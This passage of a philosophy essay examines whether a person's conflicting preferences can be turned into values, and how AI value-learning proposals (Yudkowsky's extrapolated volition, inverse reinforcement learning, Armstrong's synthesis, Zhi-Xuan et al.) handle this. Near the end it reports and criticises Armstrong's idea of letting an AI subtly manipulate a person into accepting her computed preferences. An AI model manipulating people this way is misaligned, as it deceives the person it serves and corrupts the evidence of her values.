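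He therefore treats hypothetical selves as advisers. Mara can imagine what she would think after the week alone and after the talk, and learn from both. Imagining the week alone might make her notice that she is still interested in the job when there is nobody to impress, and imagining the talk might make her notice that her father dreads being a burden. She can then decide how far to trust each hypothetical self. One of Carlsmith's friends was distressed by the thought that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, even if every idealization procedure led to it.

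This is a large change to idealizing subjectivism. If a person may reject her idealized self, that self's attitudes can't settle what is valuable relative to her. Carlsmith accepts this and says the result is closer to existentialism.

He draws partly on Ruth Chang, who has a more developed account of how choosing could create a reason. Chang distinguishes given reasons, which a person has regardless of what she wills, from reasons that she creates by committing herself. When two options are on a par, the given reasons don't favour either one. Mara can then commit herself to one consideration, such as her father's need for company, and so give herself a new reason to stay. Another woman with the same sentiments could commit herself to her career and have most reason to go.

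On this view, Mara doesn't need a further reason to make one commitment instead of the other, because the given reasons don't settle the choice. But she should avoid drifting, as she would if she took the job only because everyone had already congratulated her.

Without the condition that given reasons have run out, Mara could give herself a reason to eat bricks by resolving to eat them. Chang thinks that given reasons come from values that don't depend on a person's will or desires. A preference-based account would have to use Mara's sentiments instead, and then it must determine when those have run out. If a point of love is worth between 1 and 1.5 points of anything else, her raw totals put the job ahead of staying at every weight in the range, so a commitment to her father can't decide the matter. If the range extends to 3, the job no longer always wins, and a commitment can decide. Mara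 therefore needs to know which weights are acceptable before she knows whether she is free to choose.

A reason that Mara creates by an act of will may also be too easy to remove. Hobbes argued that someone who is bound only to himself is not bound, because he can release himself whenever he likes. If Mara finds the second winter of nursing unbearable, it seems she could withdraw her commitment. A defender of Chang might answer that by then she has made promises, turned down the job and grown used to her father's company. That would probably keep her there, but much of her reason to stay would then come from her promises and new attachments, not her original commitment.

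White asks whether a commitment changes the sort of person someone is even when she backslides. Suppose Mara commits herself to staying and a month later spends her evenings looking at jobs abroad. If her commitment created a reason to stay, she is failing to meet a standard she set for herself. Someone who looked only at her behavior might conclude that she hasn't changed, but that seems further from how she would see it, especially if she feels ashamed.

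### Whether she can still choose wrongly

Even if Mara's decision partly fixes what is good for her, she can make many mistakes. She might stay because she thinks her father has three years to live when he will be well by spring. She might believe that she has committed herself to him when she is just afraid of failing abroad. Having decided to stay, she might spend so much time arguing with his doctors that he gets little of her company. And if commitments count only between options that her sentiments seriously support, deciding to eat bricks can't make it good for her.

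But she can't be wrong if she sees both options clearly and commits herself to one, even though being wrong in that way is probably what she fears most. Greif argues that Street's theory has a related limit, because it gives no way to identify which of a person's value judgments are incorrect.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay found it as odd to call such choices infallible as to call someone's taste in food infallible, and suggested that at some level the word "correct" stops making sense. Carlsmith agreed that "infallible" may have the wrong implications, but said these choices don't feel like matters of taste. When he imagines choosing between the happy puppies and galaxy Joe's world, he still hopes he isn't making a giant mistake.

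Perhaps that feeling is a habit. Most decisions people agonize over involve facts they don't know, so they are usually right to worry about error, and they may go on worrying when no such facts remain. Some kinds of regret are harder to explain. Suppose Mara stays, and at sixty she concludes that she should have gone, although she has learned nothing new about the job or her father. On this view, she may have adopted a new standard, but she can't have discovered that her choice was wrong all along, which is how many people would describe their own regrets.

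### Three possibilities about reflection

Whether such a discovery is possible depends on whether there are facts about how to turn a mix of sentiments into preferences. Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* sets out a range of views on this. The first two include facts about what everyone should value, and the sixth has no normative facts, not even about what is rational. The third, fourth and fifth are the most relevant to a preference-based account.

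Wei Dai's third alternative is that there are facts about how to translate things that aren't yet preferences into preferences. These things include emotions, drives, vague moral intuitions and circular preferences. The fourth is that there are no such facts, but each person's reflection converges on a single result, which she can reasonably call her real values. The fifth is that reflection diverges, and where a person ends up may depend on whether she drank a cup of coffee first. Even if the fifth is true, agents that are already rational, as Clippy might be, would still have real values.

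These alternatives can be applied to Mara as follows:

| Alternative | After the week alone | After the talk | What is best for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: facts about translation | Job | Job | Staying, if the correct translation favours it |
| Fourth: convergent reflection | Stay | Stay | Staying |
| Fifth: divergent reflection | Job | Stay | No fact, unless her decision creates one |

A reader couldn't see how the third alternative differs from the fourth. Wei Dai replied that on the third, someone could reach a stable result by a convergent process and still have done it wrong. Mara could therefore be mistaken even after all the reflection she would want, whereas on the fourth she could be mistaken only until she had finished reflecting.

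Full-information theorists are looking for facts of the third kind, and Street's claim that deeper judgments take priority would state such a fact if she could defend it. Those who let Mara choose her own procedure need something like the fourth alternative to be true, at least for the procedures she might choose. Carlsmith's advice to create oneself fits the fifth alternative, but he would also give it under the fourth, because he thinks a person can reject a self even if all her reflection leads to it.

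Wei Dai finds the third alternative plausible because it would be strange if there were facts about what is rational but none about how to become rational. But this might not be so strange. Drivers need to keep to the same side of the road, but neither side is the correct one. Likewise, Mara may have to give up one of her three circular preferences even if there is no fact about which one she should give up.

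Whether reflection converges is partly an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one attitude to another. Mara would probably still love her father after either the cottage or the talk, but her ideas about what she should give up for him would probably depend on which of the two she had experienced.

Someone who isn't sure whether her reflection converges might decide to trust it anyway. If it converges, she gains by following it, and if it doesn't, no result is better than another, so she seems to lose nothing. A reader of Carlsmith's essay objects that this holds only for people without firm convictions, because someone who has them could give up something she thinks worth fighting for and get an arbitrary result. The reader suggests that such people use conservative procedures, ones they are fairly confident won't overturn what they are sure of. Mara could then leave her love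 for her father out of the experiment and reflect only on how much of her work to give up for him. This would exclude the company's course, and perhaps the thousand years of thinking, but it wouldn't help her choose between the week alone and the talk.

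## Proposals to compute a person's values for an AI to follow

Mara can decide for herself how to reflect and when to stop, but a programmer who wants a computer to work out what is good for her has to write the procedure down in advance, including what to do when her attitudes conflict. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to specify such a procedure because they expect future AI systems to act on people's behalf with little supervision. They face the same philosophical problem as everyone else, but a computer couldn't run their procedure if they left a step vague.

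### Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) begins with a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's *decision* is to take box A, while his *volition* is for box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was.

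This case is like the cherry pie example, but Yudkowsky also needs a machine to find the person's volition. He says that nobody has a small display on the back of the neck that shows it, much as Carlsmith says that people have no slot for their values. The AI would have to take a model of Fred's mind and apply an idealization procedure, which Yudkowsky calls a dynamic. He adds that a dynamic isn't necessarily a good procedure, since a programmer could write one that replaces Fred with a potted plant in the simulation and reads the answer off its waving leaves.

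In the full proposal, the AI acts where the volitions of many people agree, which is why Yudkowsky calls it "coherent". For one person, the dynamic mainly works out what he would want if he knew more, thought faster and were more the person he wishes he were. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, gives a similar list: more knowledge, more arguments and more self-understanding, perhaps with more self-control. The entry acknowledges that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others.

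Yudkowsky's answer is clearest in his example of Fred, who decides to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. He also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky supposes that this hope would grow stronger over the years and that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so he leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Fred's higher-order attitude takes priority partly because it would last, which is a better reason than the mere fact that it is about another desire. But this doesn't help with Mara's case, because she doesn't want to lose either her love or her ambition.

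Yudkowsky has three terms for the ways an extrapolation can go wrong, and each of them fits a problem that Mara has already had.

| Term | What it measures | Mara's case |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the result is | Visiting the office first leads to the job, and visiting the ward first leads to staying |
| Muddle | How far the person contradicts herself | Whichever option she has, she prefers another |
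| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the result to her present self | A vastly enlarged Mara wants her to build galaxy Joe's mirrors |

At a short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained the result. At a medium distance, she would agree only after a long education. At a long distance, she would find the result incomprehensible.

When spread and muddle are too high, Yudkowsky's AI "does not guess" but calls a programmer or shuts itself down. He also wants it to be more willing to prevent things than to promote them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Similarly, the AI might stop Mara from burning her notes for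 the book without urging her to write it.

These are sensible precautions for a powerful machine, but they don't determine what is good for her. The AI would stop if there were no fact about which option was best, or if there were one it couldn't work out. Yudkowsky calls his three measures ad hoc and gives no formula for any of them, so his proposal is a sketch.

The Arbital entry addresses brainwashing by comparing what is right to the number of apples on a table. A person can miscount the apples, but a pill that changes her count doesn't change how many there are. Likewise, the entry ties what is right for her to the extrapolation of the mind she has now, so a pill that gave her new desires wouldn't change what is right for her. On this view, the employer's residential course can't make the job good for Mara, even if its graduates are grateful.

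That deals with the course better than asking whether she would endorse it afterwards. But everyone who counts apples is trying to do the same calculation, whereas Mara's present mind might fit several calculations about equally well, one for each way of weighing her sentiments. Starting from her present mind doesn't determine which of them to use.

### One pattern of behaviour, three sets of preferences

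Instead of simulating Mara, an AI could infer what she wants by watching what she does. AI researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the AI couldn't work out what she wants from her behaviour alone, even if it knew exactly what she would do in every situation.

They divide a person into two parts. The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much she values it. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and it includes all her skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. Suppose Mara stays with her father. At least three descriptions fit:

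| Description of Mara | Reward for staying | Reward for the job or the book | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Perfectly anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| No preferences | 0 | 0 | Stays, whatever the rewards are |

The same construction works for everything else she does. In each situation, the first description assigns a reward of 1 to whatever she does there, and the second assigns it −1. Any reward function will fit if the planner ignores it and produces her behaviour regardless.

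Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data by preferring the simplest, so one might hope that simplicity would rule out the anti-rational Mara. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument then goes as follows:

1. Take the simplest combination of planner and reward function that fits Mara's behaviour.
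2. Applying that planner to that reward function produces her behaviour, which takes very little extra code.
3. Given her behaviour, a little more code produces any of the three descriptions in the table.
4. So each of the three is at most slightly more complex than the simplest description possible.

A realistic description of Mara is probably much more complex, because it has to include the exact size of each of her biases. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. They do show that negating both the planner and the reward function in a realistic description gives an opposite description of about the same complexity. If Mara really loves her father and sometimes neglects him because she is tired, the opposite description is that she hates him and is so bad at acting on her hatred that she behaves in exactly the same way.

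All this assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true description of Mara is a single symbol, but they would need to know that description first.

An AI that acts on a wrong description of a person's values could do serious harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that if nothing narrows down the possible reward functions, then whatever the AI does, its loss under at least one of them is at least half the largest loss possible.

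Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about people's values or rationality that can't come from observation alone. People judge what others want all the time and often agree. The two researchers explain this by saying that people already share such assumptions. The economists who looked for Mara's true ranking also relied on one when they assumed that she chooses the better option more often than the worse.

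This result doesn't show that Mara has no values. She has feelings and thoughts that the observer can't see, and these may easily rule out that she hates her father. But it is a serious problem for anyone who thinks preferences are only patterns in what people choose, because on that view nothing else distinguishes a Mara who loves her father from one who hates him.

### What existing systems assume

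AI developers already use a simple version of this inference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare possible outputs of an AI system, and the developers fit a reward function to the comparisons and train the system to score well on it. According to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the most common assumption in such work is that people are "Boltzmann-rational":

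probability of choosing an option ∝ exp(*β* × utility of the option)

A large *β* means that the person nearly always chooses the best option, and a *β* of zero means that she chooses at random. This has the same form as the logit model of error, which already fitted Mara badly. Fitting it to her thirty answers as closely as possible gives these results:

| Comparison | Mara's answers | Fitted model |
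|---|---|---|
| Job over book | 80% | 60% |
| Book over staying | 70% | 50% |
| Staying over job | 60% | 40% |

The model ranks the job first and the other two options equal. Its predictions are off by 20 percentage points each time, always in the direction of Mara's cycle, because a single set of utilities can't produce a cycle. Reversing all the utilities and making *β* negative would give the same predictions. The modeller rules out an anti-rational Mara only by assuming that *β* is positive.

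Researchers have also built programs that infer someone's preferences together with a particular bias, such as giving too much weight to the near future. These programs do better when the person has that bias, but they can miss any bias that nobody thought to include.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more general assumption called resource rationality, which is that people make mistakes largely because they use limited time, memory and attention fairly sensibly. An AI that assumes this can infer a person's goal from a failed plan and give more weight to choices the person made after thinking for longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this may avoid the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. It seems to exclude the anti-rational Mara, since hardly anyone would save effort by planning carefully to get what they least want. It helps less with her cycle, which remains even after she has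 thought about it as much as she can.

### Whether a bias can be told apart from a value

All these methods treat some of what a person does as evidence of her values and the rest as error. Phil Goetz doubts that human behaviour divides this way. He retells a possibly untrue story about a psychology professor who paced as he lectured. His students agreed to look interested when he moved left and bored when he moved right. By the end of the term he was giving the whole lecture from the front left corner, and he was surprised when they asked him why.

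The professor might have had a bias towards the left side of the room, or a preference for attentive students. If he kept standing on the left the next term, in front of a new class, perhaps the preference had turned into a bias. Goetz thinks there is no right answer as to whether it was a bias or a preference.

He also argues that people have no consistent rule for sorting such cases. Sexual desire evolved because it leads to children, but few people think a couple using contraception are mistaken about what they want. We seem to count the desire itself as the value, not the purpose it evolved for. By the same rule, a craving for sugar is a value even when it ruins someone's health, and so is a fear of snakes in a world where every snake is friendly. Yet many people would call at least one of these a bias.

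Goetz concludes that a value consists of a person's knowledge, ways of thinking and surroundings together, so changing any of them changes the value. If he is right, nobody can extrapolate Mara's values to a better-informed Mara, because the better-informed Mara would have different ones.

This goes too far. Someone who learns that a glass contains poison still values staying alive, and people move to new countries without losing everything they care about. The professor could also answer part of the question himself. If he heard about the trick, he would probably say he liked the students' attention and had no interest in the left side of the room.

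But this reply relies on what the professor would say about himself, which gives one of his attitudes authority over another. With Mara, it isn't clear what to rely on. If her father's phone calls make her more willing to stay, one could call this a bias towards whatever is on her mind, or say that his voice reminds her how much she loves him. Her behaviour would be the same either way, and she might not know which description to accept.

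### Armstrong's synthesis

Stuart Armstrong accepts that computing a person's values requires assumptions, and in 2019 he proposed a procedure in which he states many of them openly. The procedure turns the attitudes a person has at about one moment into a single utility function. He describes this as constructing the person's preferences rather than discovering them, and he would accept a result that is adequate but inelegant.

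The computation starts from what he calls partial preferences, which *Simple and composite partial preferences* explains as preferences within a person's own mental model of a situation, such as "this painting is better than that one" or "that was embarrassing". An AI could find them by asking hypothetical questions, which have to be short because a long one might create the preference it was meant to find. Asking Mara whether she would like her father to have company at dinner probably wouldn't create a preference, but showing her an hour-long film about lonely old men could.

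Partial preferences are part of what goes on in a person's head, so two people who behave identically can have different ones, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't apply. Armstrong acknowledges that counting these mental states as the person's preferences is a choice that nothing in the world compels. Answers to even short questions can be influenced. One of his examples is whether to sacrifice a human life to save a holy relic. Someone who thinks of the relic as a mere object will say no at once, while someone who thinks of the millions who have worshipped it may say yes just as quickly.

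The next step is to group similar partial preferences and extend them to situations the person has never considered. The AI then puts them on a common scale, which again raises the problem of rescaling strengths, and adds them up according to their weights. Armstrong would give less weight to preferences about very strange situations, where people's concepts may stop working. The procedure also has to turn circular partial preferences into a utility function. *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* gives the example of someone who thinks that Australian cities get nicer as you go clockwise round the coast.

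Higher-order preferences then raise or lower the weights of other preferences. Suppose Mara wishes she were less ambitious, and the strength of this wish is subtracted from each of her ambition's scores, down to a minimum of zero. Her raw totals of 12 for the job and 9 for staying become equal if the wish has a strength of 3, and any stronger wish puts staying first. A weak wish would therefore not overrule a strong ambition, as it would if higher-order attitudes had automatic authority, but this method requires the wish and the ambition to be measured in the same unit.

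A person's attitudes about the procedure can also change it. *Toy model #6* treats rationality this way, as just one means of resolving conflicts between preferences. Coherence then matters as much as the person wants it to, which is close to Carlsmith's suggestion that coherence might be one value among many.

*Full toy model for preference learning* works through the example of an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The robot's answers vary with the wording of the question, so Armstrong gives each preference an average weight and a measure of how much it varies. The robot may also want the procedure to count unsteady preferences for less, in which case Armstrong subtracts the variation from the weight.

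Mara could hold the same attitude. Suppose her scores for ambition vary by 5 points depending on the wording, and her scores for love and independence vary by 1.

| | Job abroad (A) | Book (B) | Stay near father (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard total | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| Total after subtracting the variation | 6 | 3 | 7 |

Taking the job ranks first under the standard method, while staying ranks first under the method Mara favours. Armstrong would combine the two results, giving the standard one a default weight and the other the weight of her attitude. Staying then ranks first only if her attitude has more than three times the default weight. But the default weight is not one of Mara's attitudes, so the system's designer has to supply it.

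The robot's case contains other choices of this kind. The robot dislikes seeing blue eggs move along a conveyor belt, but it has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg on the floor. The procedure gives both groups of outcomes the same average value, so some positions on the belt get a positive value, although common sense suggests that none of them should. A theorist who accepted partial orderings would have left the two groups unranked.

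Armstrong hopes that such choices won't matter much, because any reasonable version should avoid disasters. The point about disasters is plausible. If Mara strongly wants her father not to suffer, no sensible way of adding up her preferences will recommend neglecting him. But avoiding disasters doesn't settle which of three acceptable options she should choose. Armstrong found something similar when he tried to rank the Star Wars films. He was sure of the best and the worst, but thought much of the order could have been different in another mood.

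Armstrong also leaves unresolved the problem that many people would reject a list of their "real" preferences simply because a machine had produced it. He suggests involving the person in the construction, and even considers letting the AI subtly manipulate her into accepting the result. Such manipulation undermines the whole approach. If Mara accepts the utility function only because the AI has manipulated her, her acceptance is no evidence that it expresses her values.

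Armstrong calculated the robot's utility function by hand after failing to find a suitable machine-learning system. He also assumed that a learning algorithm would recognize which differences between the robot's answers were unimportant. Making that distinction is much of the difficulty with a real person, so the toy model clarifies the design but doesn't test it.

### Reasons and roles instead of preferences

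Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this whole line of work is wrong to start from preferences. A preference only ranks one option above another, without explaining why. People construct their preferences from reasons and from richer concepts such as honesty, beauty or health. If an AI knows only that Mara prefers staying to taking the job, it can't tell what she would think of a similar job in her father's town. It could make a good guess if it knew that she wants to eat with him most evenings.

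They propose modelling human decisions in three stages: evaluate, commensurate and decide. A person first judges her options separately by each of her values. She then weighs these judgments against each other as far as she can, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, she acts on whatever ordering she has. Mara's three sentiments fit the first stage well, but she has trouble weighing the resulting judgments in the second, which this model allows and a utility function does not.

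The second stage can instead use methods, mentioned by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in which one value has to reach a minimum before another counts. Mara might require at least 2 points for love and then follow her ambition, in which case she would take the job. With a minimum of 3 points, only staying would qualify. The model can represent either rule but doesn't determine which one is hers.

Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, may make the first stage easier to build. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that such models have learned a fair amount about how people use evaluative words, but that on their own they would be poor models of a person. A machine might therefore give a good account of what it means to be a dutiful daughter, but not of how much being one matters to Mara. The three-stage model is a proposal for research, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present it as a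 description of how people decide, not as a design for an AI.

They argue that an AI can learn a reward function for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. For other tasks, it should follow standards that suit its social role, and everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. A general assistant should try to be a *good assistant* rather than satisfy its user's preferences as fully as possible. In Mara's case, a good assistant would presumably check the salary, find out what nursing costs and point out that she could ask to work from her father's town, rather than accept the job on her behalf because her scores came to 12.

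This seems a better way to treat Mara than any of the calculations, and it doesn't require her to have a complete ranking. It also changes the question from what is good for her to how an assistant should treat her. Someone can agree that an assistant should behave like this and still hold that Mara's good depends on what she wants, just as someone can think doctors should respect a patient's refusal without thinking that refusing is always good for the patient.

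The assistant can't avoid Mara's conflict entirely either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the goals of the person it is meant to help. If Mara asks the assistant which option would be better for her, it needs either a view about what her goals are and how they fit together, or a good reason for telling her that there may be no answer.
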